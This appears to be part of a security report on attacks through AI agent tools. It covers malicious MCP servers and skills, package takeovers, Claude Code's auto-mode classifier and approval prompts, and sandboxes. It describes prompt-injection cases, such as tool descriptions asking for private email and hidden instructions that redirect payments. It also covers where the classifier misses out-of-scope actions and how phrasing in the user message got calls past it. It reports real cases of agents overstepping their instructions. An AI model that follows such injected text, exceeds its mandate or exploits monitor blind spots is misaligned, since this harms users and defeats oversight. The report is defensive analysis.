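These rules would have kept the publisher of postmark-mcp from using a name based on Postmark's domain. But the publisher could have listed the package under `io.github.phanpak/` and passed every check. A user would have needed to notice the prefix and know it wasn't Postmark's.

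The MCP Registry's rules help less after a takeover. An attacker who controls a maintainer's GitHub account can prove control of it as the maintainer would. Publishing under a domain-based name requires a private key, but a project that stores that key in its GitHub secrets could lose it to an altered workflow, as MemTensor lost its tokens. The registry holds descriptions and links rather than code, and leaves malware scanning to the package registries and other catalogues. Its rules did not apply to MemTensor's plugin, which was made for OpenClaw and was not an MCP server.

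A genuine account can also keep its publishing access after its owner stops contributing. SafeDep's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* describes how an attacker in June 2026 republished 143 packages of Mastra, a toolkit for building agents. The attacker used the account of a former contributor whose access nobody had revoked.

### Signatures

To create a digital signature, the signer's software computes a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if the file changes, and signs that fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file was signed with that private key and has not changed since.

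npm signs every version it accepts, and users can check these signatures with the command `npm audit signatures`. A valid result shows that the file is the one npm received, which protects against tampering on the way to the user. It would not have helped with postmark-mcp or with MemTensor, because npm had received exactly the files that the attackers uploaded.

A developer's signature would provide more protection if the signing key were on a separate device, because someone with only MemTensor's publishing tokens could not have produced the signature. But installers would have to know the developer's key and refuse unsigned versions, and neither npm nor PyPI requires developers to sign their packages this way. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures, a long-established kind of developer signature, in 2023 because hardly anyone could use them.

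### Provenance records

A provenance record shows which repository, commit and workflow produced a package. The build service signs the record, so a publisher can't simply type in another project's name.

An impostor can still get a valid record for a package built from their own repository. Someone could detect the impostor from the record only by comparing the repository it lists with the genuine one. For postmark-mcp, that would have meant checking the record for Postmark's GitHub project.

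Whether origin records reveal a takeover depends on how the attacker publishes. If the attacker copies a token and uploads a package from another computer, that version will have no valid record from the project's workflow. The missing record is a useful warning if earlier versions had one. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has a setting that rejects a version with weaker evidence of origin than earlier versions.

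If the attacker publishes through the project's own workflow, however, the malicious version gets a genuine provenance record. In six minutes on May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development libraries. According to Security Boulevard (2026), the attacker stole no npm credentials, and the whole team used two-factor login. The packages still passed provenance checks. StepSecurity called the malware the first documented npm worm (a self-spreading program) to produce malicious packages with valid provenance.

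A similar attack on August 4 hit keyv and two related packages, which together had more than 500 million weekly downloads. Raj (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, found that the attacker had added malicious files to the main branch and that the project's normal release process had then published them. OSV's *MAL-2026-11558* (2026), the public database entry for another package in the same attack, notes that the package had valid, signed provenance.

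The provenance records in these cases correctly showed that the projects' own workflows had built the packages, but the attackers had interfered with the source code or the build. Provenance can help investigators afterwards by identifying the commit and workflow involved. Blocking a malicious package before it is installed also requires examining the package's contents.

### Publishing without long-lived tokens

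PyPI introduced its system for this, Trusted Publishing, in 2023. The maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package. During a release, GitHub gives the workflow a signed statement of its identity. PyPI checks the statement and issues a token that works only for that project and expires within minutes. PyPI (2025) recommends the system because maintainers no longer have a long-lived token to protect. npm added its own version in July 2025 and normally attaches a provenance record to public packages that use it.

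Trusted Publishing does not stop an impostor, who can set it up for their own package. For MemTensor, it would have removed the stored tokens that the attacker took. But an attacker who can change the release workflow can make it request a short-lived token or publish the malicious version. The keyv attacker succeeded this way without a stored token.

The project also has to limit who can start a release. GitHub lets a project restrict publishing to the main branch and require another person's approval, and PyPI and npm can require releases to come through that protected route. MemTensor's attacker worked outside the main branch, so these limits and Trusted Publishing together would probably have blocked the method SafeDep described. *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026) also covers release approvals alongside Trusted Publishing. Approval is hard to arrange for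 a project with one maintainer, and it stops an attack only if the second person notices the change.

Short expiry times also offer only limited protection. In November 2026, malicious versions of Microsoft's genuine agent-framework package appeared on PyPI. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) reports that the malware requested fresh tokens from GitHub and Microsoft's cloud services and sent them out immediately, before they expired.

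npm has shortened the life of its ordinary tokens too. It cancelled its old permanent ones in December 2025 and limited new publishing tokens to 90 days. That reduces the danger from forgotten tokens, but MemTensor's attacker published all four malicious versions in under four hours.

### What pinning protects

Users who had pinned the MemTensor plugin to version 0.1.20 would have been safe. Antipov notes that the malicious versions were the newest when Aikido found them, so an ordinary install command could fetch one without the user choosing it.

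Developers can easily think they have pinned a version when they haven't. When a developer adds a package, npm normally saves its version with a caret, as in `^0.1.20`. The caret also allows any later 0.1.x version, including the three malicious ones. Writing `0.1.20` without the caret pins the plugin but not necessarily its dependencies, the other packages it uses.

The Mastra attacker added one new dependency, easy-day-js, to each Mastra package and left Mastra's own code unchanged. SafeDep reports that easy-day-js was clean when it appeared on June 16, and that the attacker released a malicious version minutes before republishing the Mastra packages.

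A lock file solves this by recording the exact version and fingerprint of every package, including dependencies. OpenSourceMalware warns that lock files would not have protected anyone whose installer had selected a malicious version of agent-framework. This is true because the lock file would have recorded that version. But an existing lock file with an older version would have kept the malicious one out, as long as nobody updated it.

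When the user does move to a new version, they need some reason to think it is safe.

### A seven-day wait

Waiting gives researchers time to find malicious versions before users install them. Suppose a company waits seven days before accepting new versions, and a malicious version of a plugin appears on March 1. Suppose also, as in the table, that the registry removes it as soon as someone finds it.

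| Event | Without a wait | With a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the malicious version after two days, on March 3 | The company may run it for two days | The company never installs it |
| Researchers find it after ten days, on March 11 | The company may run it for ten days | The company may install it on March 8 and run it for three days |
| The developer releases an urgent security fix on March 1 | The company can install it at once | The company gets it on March 8 |

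If researchers need *t* days to find a malicious version and the company waits *w* days before installing an update, the longest possible exposure falls from *t* days to *t* − *w*, or to zero if *w* is larger. The wait also delays every legitimate update by *w* days.

When researchers take ten days, the benefit of cutting exposure to three days depends on what the malware does. A tool that copies outgoing email would capture three days of messages instead of ten. A program like sckit can take every key it finds when the agent first starts, so three days may be as bad as ten.

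A seven-day wait for the MemTensor updates would have ended on September 30, after the malicious versions were gone from npm. The three- or four-day wait that Tenable recommends would have ended on September 26 or 27, which might have been too early for someone who had missed the public warnings and relied on npm to remove the versions. For postmark-mcp, a seven-day wait would have been one day too short.

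Waiting before installing new versions can work even if everyone does it, because security companies examine new releases automatically and don't need victims to discover a problem. Socket warned about MemTensor within hours. Waiting works less well against malware that stays inactive or looks like an ordinary feature, because researchers may need weeks to recognise it.

The delay to security fixes is harder to avoid. If the March 1 update repairs a flaw that exposes users' stored memories, the company keeps the flaw for another week. Publishing the fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. An emergency exception would let the company install the fix immediately, but an attacker can also label a malicious update urgent, so someone has to examine the update before making the exception.

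Package managers can now delay installing a new version until it reaches a minimum age. For JavaScript packages, pnpm, Yarn and Bun added this setting in autumn 2025, and npm's installer followed in early 2026. For Python packages, pip and uv can exclude versions uploaded after a chosen date, and uv also accepts a period such as one week. pnpm and Yarn let users exempt particular packages, for example to get an urgent fix sooner.

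The setting also needs to cover dependencies. In the Mastra attack, the clean version of easy-day-js was a day old but the malicious version was only minutes old, so a rule based on each version's age would have rejected the malicious one.

Neither pinning nor waiting helps with a remote MCP server, or with outside content like the page that AIR's skill relied on.

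## Approval prompts and the automated check that replaced them

Pinning and waiting affect which version of a tool a user installs. If that version is malicious, the next chance to stop it comes when the agent is about to call the tool. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked the user to approve the call. In auto mode, now the default, a second AI model normally checks it instead.

### How call volume changes the risk

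A user who installs an email server decides once to trust it, and that decision covers every message the agent later sends through it. If the server secretly copies each message, the number leaked is roughly the number sent per day times the number of days before someone notices. At 200 emails a day, an agent using a tool like postmark-mcp would leak 1,600 messages in eight days, about as long as the malicious version was the newest one on npm. A person sending 20 emails a day by hand would leak 160 in the same period.

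This calculation applies to tools that leak data as it passes through them, but not to programs like sckit, which can take every stored key the first time they run.

Rare mistakes also become regular when an agent makes many calls. If one call in 10,000 does serious harm, an agent that makes 20 calls a day will cause harm about once every 500 days. At 200 calls a day, it will do so about every 50 days, and a team running ten such agents can expect harm about every five days.

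### How long agents work without a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which used company data from spring 2026, found that the median agent turn lasted one minute. One turn in a hundred lasted more than 27 minutes, and one in a thousand more than 94. These figures include idle time, so a long turn doesn't always mean many tool calls. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process.

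According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Many people also supervise several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran at least three agents simultaneously at some point each week, and 26.6% used skills. Within OpenAI's research teams, agents worked 3.1 days for every human workday by mid-August, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

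As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were still watching. Such supervision can catch an agent that is editing the wrong file, but users have no reason to interrupt a tool that is secretly copying email.

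### What approval rates show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

The 97% figure doesn't prove that people approve without reading. If one prompt in a hundred was for a command the user should refuse, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99%. Dangerous actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible.

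The rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic probably counts it as a rejection when a user chooses to keep planning in order to change the plan. Many of the 39% may therefore be ordinary disagreements about how to do the work. Still, the difference suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional question about something they understand than to a stream of questions about individual commands. Researchers would have to show people a dangerous command to find out whether they notice the danger.

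### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

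The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out how many commands both stopped, each stopped alone, and neither stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
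| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have helped very little. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%. That is well below their overall rate, so these commands were apparently hard for people to catch too.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation. Alternatively, testers who were careless from the start may have clicked through prompts faster and reached 50 sooner, which would make them a larger share of the later group.

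Anthropic paid for this study and had an interest in the outcome because it was promoting auto mode. The testers also had less to lose than a developer whose laptop holds an employer's keys, and some may have approved a dangerous command because they assumed the test environment was disposable. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

Developers at work may well do better than the testers did, but even if they stopped three times as many dangerous commands, they would catch only about 41%. The study is therefore good evidence that auto mode catches obviously dangerous commands more often than a person who has already answered many prompts, even if the true gap is smaller. It is weaker evidence that auto mode is the better reviewer overall, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless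 commands auto mode and the testers each blocked.

### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a working company database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

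This is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own mode. If developers kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if the approvals helped.

The comparison also depends on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report. If they flagged 100 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, the reported rates would mean about six harmful sessions per 1,000 in manual mode and seven in auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly worse.

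### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls the second model a classifier, because it sorts actions into those that may run and those that may not. Many actions never reach it. Anthropic's documentation sets out the order of decisions:

1. The user's own rules apply first. Narrow allow-rules still let an action run without further checks, although auto mode suspends the broadest ones.
2. Claude Code approves most actions that only read data and most edits inside the project folder.
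3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to MCP tools.

The classifier therefore normally reviews the call that emails Dana the March invoice. But if the user has saved a rule allowing the email tool, the call runs without review. A setting that sends all shell commands to the classifier does not change this, because it suspends only the rules for shell commands.

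When Claude Code itself requests a check, the classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because a mistaken agent might argue persuasively for a bad action, or the results that tools return, because an attacker could hide instructions in them. If text on a web page leads the agent to try to post a file of passwords to a stranger's website, the classifier reads the tool call that would post the file but not the text on the page.

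This protection also hides information the classifier sometimes needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't check whose job that was, because that information was in a tool result. A separate program scans tool results for hostile instructions and warns the agent when it finds something suspicious.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise the model considers the same material again and reasons before deciding.

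The automated check's rules are written in ordinary language. By default, only the project folder and the code repositories already connected to it count as trusted destinations, but a company can add its own services. According to Anthropic, a user can override many of the blocks by explicitly requesting the exact action. For example, "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but a direct instruction to force-push a branch does.

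Exfiltration is in a stricter category, which is blocked even when the user explicitly requests it. To send such data, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule helps only if the classifier identifies an action as exfiltration. Emailing an outside customer is often legitimate, so the classifier has to assess whether the user authorised sending that information to that recipient.

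When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason, usually the name of the rule, and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to answer, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent continues with the rest of its work.

### Error rates of the first version

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the mode might still allow some risky actions and recommended using it in isolated environments.

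Anthropic tested that version on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts at exfiltration.

| Test | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial exfiltration attempts | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

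The second stage removed most of the false alarms but let through more of the harmful actions. Even with a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 200 calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic accepts this because the agent usually only has to try again after a false block.

The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a pull request's history. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably" a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

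### Later tests

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. The 7% covers both attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and attacks it had withheld. Among the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

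Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attacks ten times each, using hostile text to try to redirect the agent. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because even in bypass mode, which runs without it, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time.

Researchers outside Anthropic found much higher miss rates on a different kind of problem. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents maintenance tasks such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the task allowed (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%). The checkers in Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, approved 93% and 80% of their own agents'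 out-of-scope actions.

Most of these failures came from incomplete instructions. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that were neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of projects. The test allowed it to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't include that restriction.

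When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests, Claude Code's miss rate on the same 24 actions fell to 8%, and it blocked only 2% of permitted actions. None of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action when it repeated the tasks with the limits stated.

The sample was small, and Claude Code's classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three runs with the original requests. The tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, so 54% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in everyday use. The results do show that the classifier can't reliably infer limits that the user leaves out.

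*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much unnecessary access auto mode leaves open. For 97 ordinary tasks, such as updating a rent payment, the researchers presented the classifier with calls that the task didn't need. They weighted each call by the harm it could do, so that an irreversible payment counted 27 times as much as an unnecessary read.

By this measure, auto mode allowed 30% of the unnecessary access. Four research systems using the same AI model allowed between 8% and 11%. A list of the tools each task needed, with no limits on how the agent used them, would have allowed 36%, only slightly more than auto mode.

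Auto mode was much less disruptive than most of the stricter systems. It lowered the agent's task completion rate from 92.4% to 89.0%, while two of the four research systems lowered it by more than 20 percentage points. It also made some fine distinctions, such as allowing the correct new amount in the rent task but blocking changes to zero and to one cent.

The comparison isn't exact, because Sharma and colleagues could score auto mode only on calls that its agent agreed to make. They also had to put the test instructions in the system prompt, where developers set an agent's general behaviour. When they put the same instructions in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. That is reasonable for a check that treats the user's words as permission, but it means anyone who persuades a user to paste in a request may also get past the classifier.

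Auto mode may be good at recognising obvious danger but less good at deciding what a task requires, which would explain these results. A malicious tool can make its requests harder to judge by asking for data that looks relevant to the task.

### What neither reviewer can see

The person and the classifier both check a call before the tool's code runs, so neither check would have caught the recipient that postmark-mcp added afterwards. Removing reviewer fatigue makes no difference here, because even an attentive person could have read all 1,600 calls in the earlier example without finding anything wrong.

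The problem also occurs with tools that aren't malicious. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) describes a developer who approves a command to save changes to a project's history. The project has a script that runs before each save and adds other changed files. In nine of 20 test runs, the command saved an extra file that the approval didn't mention. Wang set up the script deliberately, so the 45% rate doesn't predict how often this happens in ordinary projects, but the tests show that an approved command can trigger changes the developer didn't approve.

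Anthropic has closed part of this gap. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines what the script does, because the code appears in the agent's earlier calls. But if the script comes with a skill, the classifier doesn't receive its contents, even if the agent reads the file first. It may receive only a command such as `python convert.py`.

### What a check on each call can still catch

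A check can stop an attack when the harmful part appears in the call itself. The table applies auto mode's published rules to the earlier cases. Nobody has reported testing auto mode on these cases, so the last column describes what should happen under those rules.

| Case | What the reviewer can see | What a check on the call could do |
|---|---|---|
| A skill that tells the agent to blind-copy sales emails to a stranger | The stranger's address in the call | Block the email, unless the user asked for that copy |
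| A weather tool whose description asks for recent emails | Private messages in a request about the weather | Block the request |
| AIR's skill after its web page changed | A command to download and run a script | Block the command, which breaks a default rule |
| A malicious script inside a skill | The command that starts the script | Little, unless the command itself looks suspicious |
| postmark-mcp | An ordinary email to the right person | Nothing |
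| MemTensor's plugin | No call, because the plugin starts the theft itself | Nothing |

The classifier might have an advantage over a person in a case like AIR's skill. A person would have expected an installation, but the classifier would have a specific rule against running downloaded code, and the instructions on AIR's page could not reach it directly.

People can still be useful reviewers if they have few decisions to make. Claude Code lets users require a prompt for particular actions even in auto mode, and Anthropic recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to the systems a company runs on. The testers did better early in a session, which supports saving prompts for such cases.

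That is harder to arrange for an email tool, because a settings-file rule for an MCP tool can't single out messages to new recipients. Prompting for every message would mean 200 approval requests a day, and by the afternoon the user would probably approve them as automatically as the testers did.

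## Sandboxes, declared permissions and narrow credentials

The user of an email tool that handles 200 messages a day needs limits that hold even when nobody reads the tool's calls. These limits apply to the code as it runs, and restrict which files it can open, which addresses it can contact and what it can do with its credential. They apply equally to malicious and honest tools, so nobody has to work out the author's intentions first.

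### How a sandbox stops a password thief

A sandbox can stop the skill described earlier, which converts spreadsheets with `python convert.py` and then posts the developer's login keys to a web address. If the sandbox closes off the key folder, the operating system blocks the script from opening it. If the script can read the keys but the sandbox blocks connections to unfamiliar addresses, the keys stay on the machine. Both rules work even if no scanner recognises the script as malicious.

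In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) tested both rules on a malicious MCP server they had written to steal a login key. Without restrictions, the server stole the key. When they blocked its network access, it could read the key but not send it. When they also restricted its file access, it could not read the key.

Anthropic recommends restricting file and network access together, because a gap in one can let a program bypass the other. For example, a program that can write to any file could add a command to one that the computer runs at the next login. That command would run outside the sandbox, with full network access.

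A sandbox protects only against programs that run inside it. The ClawHavoc skills got Mac users to paste a command into the terminal, where it ran outside the agent's sandbox.

### AgentBound: permissions that the author declares

AgentBound, a research design from two Swiss universities, gives each MCP server its own sandbox. The server's author writes a manifest, a short file that describes the server and lists the capabilities it needs. There are 18 to choose from, such as reading files, making outgoing connections or using the camera. Bühler and colleagues adapted the list from Android's permissions, removing those that only make sense on a phone and adding some for desktop computers.

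The manifest lists general kinds of access, such as reading files or making outgoing connections, and the user chooses the folder or approves particular addresses. An author whose server always contacts the same address can suggest it in the manifest. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops the run.

AgentBound enforces these choices by starting the server in a container made with Docker, a program for isolating software. The container holds only the approved folders and settings, and a firewall allows connections only to approved addresses. The server's code needs no changes. However, AgentBound installs the package before it turns on the firewall, so a malicious installation script, like the one in the Nx attack, could send out anything already in the container, which might include the server's key.

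The researchers used AI models to write manifests for 296 of the most popular MCP servers. According to these manifests, 83.1% of the servers make outgoing connections, 79.6% read environment variables (settings that often contain keys) and 74.1% read files. A server built to steal keys would use the same three capabilities, so the manifest alone is little help in judging whether a server is dangerous. Much depends on which folders and addresses the user approves.

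Bühler and colleagues report that the generated manifests were 80.9% accurate. They asked the developers of 96 of the 296 servers to check their manifests, and 74% never replied. Of the rest, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The 80.9% appears to be the 17 acceptances out of 21 decisions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 92%.

The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two versions agreed on 96.5% of individual capabilities, but that figure overstates how well they matched because it includes capabilities that neither version listed, such as Bluetooth. The whole manifest matched for 28 of the 48 servers, or 58%. Most of the errors were missing capabilities, which would make a legitimate tool fail.

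In security tests on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections, AgentBound stopped attacks that opened forbidden files or contacted unapproved addresses. For example, it blocked a maps server that secretly switched from Google's address to another one. It did not stop a time-zone tool whose description contained an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a stranger, because the transfers still went through a permitted service and only the recipient changed. AgentBound's rules can limit which services a server contacts, but not what it requests from them.

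AgentBound is fast enough for everyday use. It added a few hundred milliseconds to server startup and less than one millisecond to each later operation. The researchers did not run the 296 popular servers under their generated manifests, so the tests don't show how many would have stopped working.

### Wassette: tools that start with no access

Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) describes a different design, in which a tool has no access until someone grants it. Wassette runs tools written as WebAssembly components. WebAssembly is a program format first created for web browsers, and its programs can reach files or the internet only through functions that the host provides. WASI is the standard for these functions, and its *Security* document states that such code has "no ambient authority".

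Users normally write the policy by talking to the agent. Microsoft's *Managing Permissions* gives the example of asking the agent to let a weather tool contact api.weather.com. The agent calls one of Wassette's own permission tools, and Wassette saves the grant in a policy file for that component. If the component tries anything else, Wassette blocks the attempt and returns an error.

This is convenient, but it lets the agent help decide what its tools can reach. Hostile text could include instructions to grant a tool more access. In Microsoft's demonstration, the user has to approve a new web domain first, but this would do little to protect someone who approves prompts out of habit. Microsoft also warns that users may occasionally have to tell the agent to "please fix the permission errors". That is a risky habit, because the obvious fix is to grant the access, and a malicious tool can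 cause the same error as a legitimate one.

The policy itself may also come from an unknown source. Mossaka (2025), in *Permission System Design*, explains that Wassette could already load a policy from a web address. Signatures and checksums, which would let Wassette detect a changed policy file, were still listed as future work in July 2025.

Wassette's rules cover file paths, host names and the names of environment variables, but they can't specify an email's recipients or contents. They can also be too broad. Microsoft's list of domains that tools commonly need includes `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers Amazon's cloud storage. Anyone can rent space there, so a weather tool with this permission could upload a user's files to its author's account. Microsoft advises users to grant access only to the domains a component needs.

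There is less evidence about Wassette's performance than about AgentBound's. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes fast start-up and near-native speed but gives no measurements. It also says developers must rewrite existing MCP servers to run them in Wassette. A user therefore can't run an existing email server in Wassette unchanged, as they could with AgentBound.

### The sandboxes that come with coding agents

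When a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, it covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic, as of October 2026 local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access, so the sandbox would not have restricted postmark-mcp.

The sandbox is more useful against a malicious script in a skill, because the agent normally runs scripts as shell commands. By default, such a script can write only to the project folder and a few other places. It can still read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user forbids access to them, so the main default protection against credential theft is that the script needs approval to contact a new domain.

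Users can also sandbox MCP servers by running all of Claude Code in Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which Anthropic says takes little effort to set up. The agent and its local tools then share the same restrictions, so if the agent needs GitHub and the email tool needs Postmark, each can reach both services. AgentBound and Wassette avoid this by giving each tool its own policy.

Other products have stricter network defaults. OpenAI turns off network access for Codex by default and usually limits its commands to the project folder. Docker's *Policies*, NVIDIA's *Network Policies* and GitHub's *Network Permissions* describe similar restrictions for other ways of running agents.

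| Product | Network access by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Unrestricted, because the sandbox is off; with the sandbox on, each new domain needs approval |
| Codex | None |
| Docker's sandboxes | No web traffic, except where a rule allows it |
| NVIDIA's NemoClaw | Listed addresses only; the operator decides about others |
| GitHub's agentic workflows | Basic infrastructure, such as sites that distribute common software packages |

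Most users have to loosen such defaults to get work done. Docker offers a "Balanced" setting that allows access to AI providers, package registries, code-hosting sites and common cloud services. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar compromise within the company, where Codex can reach expected destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can permit exfiltration. A malicious script could contain a key to its author's GitHub account and use it to upload the user's files there. Claude Code's sandbox would allow the connection because the domain is permitted, and by default it does not inspect encrypted traffic.

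### What skills declare and what they do

If developers described their tools accurately, software could enforce the descriptions. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) tested the accuracy of the descriptions of 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's marketplace. For each skill, they compared the capabilities its description mentioned with those its code and instructions used. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* summarises the work.

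The researchers found 250,706 mismatches, about five per skill. They classified 163,754 of these by probable cause, attributing 81.1% to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. These percentages are shares of the classified mismatches, not of skills. They classified 8.8% of the skills as malicious.

The 81.1% also includes 8,004 mismatches that the classifier could not assign to either side. Without them, the split is 80.1% to 19.9%.

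A system that blocked every skill with a mismatch would be nearly useless. Wu and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 91% of skills, or 80% by a narrower count. Blocking all of these skills would remove more than nine others for each one the researchers classified as malicious.

A more sensible system would block only undeclared capabilities, since a skill that asks for file access and never uses it does no harm. Much of the developer oversight is of this kind. By a rough estimate from the published totals, at least two of every three blocks would still hit something harmless or unclear. About 31,000 of the classified mismatches were adversarial, and the group they came from included 99,202 undeclared capabilities. Even if all the adversarial mismatches were undeclared capabilities, they would make up only about 31% of those 99,202.

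The true share of malicious behaviour may be lower still. The researchers had people check whether skills had the capabilities in question, but not whether the labels for intent were correct. One rule labels an undeclared combination of a credential and an outgoing connection as credential theft. An honest email skill also needs both, and the analysis does not record where the data goes. If the skill's author forgot to declare these capabilities, the rule could label it as credential theft.

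Unit 42 recommends different thresholds for different capabilities. The researchers classified 96% of undeclared attempts to control the agent's instructions as adversarial, compared with 56% for credentials and 10% for file access. A marketplace could hold a skill with hidden instructions for review, but let an author correct a description that omits file access. Once the description is accurate, a sandbox can enforce it while blocking far fewer legitimate actions.

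In one of the paper's examples, a skill for editing presentations declared only file access, but a disguised line of code tried every 30 seconds to give an outsider control of the computer. Two AI models reviewed the skill and judged it safe. A sandbox that enforced the declaration would have blocked the connection, because the skill had not declared network access.

Declarations offer no such help against postmark-mcp. If an email tool declares a key and a connection to the email service, its declaration is accurate even if the tool uses both to copy messages to a stranger.

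### Testing the controls on a hidden blind copy

Suppose the user puts postmark-mcp in a strict sandbox. The tool can't open personal files, has one key and can contact only Postmark. The agent asks it to send Dana the March invoice. The tool adds the publisher's address to the BCC field and sends the request to Postmark.

The file rules don't protect the message, because the agent gave it to the tool directly. The network allowlist also allows the request, because Postmark is the permitted address. The tool would need another permitted address to download an invoice from a link, but the message text alone may be confidential.

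More detailed network rules help only a little. Docker's *Organization network access policies* explains that rules can match a request's type and path as well as its host. An employer could let a tool send messages but not search old ones. But the message to Dana and the blind copy are in the same request, so these rules can't block one without blocking the other.

Checking each call has a similar limit. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a study of security checks for agents that use MCP-style tools, argues that a check must examine the operation that would actually run. It also found that checking permission for a single call cannot detect sensitive content sent as ordinary text to an authorised destination. To stop the blind copy, a control has to check who will receive the message.

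### A key that works only for approved recipients

The email service could enforce a list of recipients itself. The user would create a key that only allows sending to Dana and a few colleagues, or to any address at the user's company. For each request, the service would check every address in the "To", "Cc" and "Bcc" fields. It would reject the invoice message because the publisher's address is not on the list.

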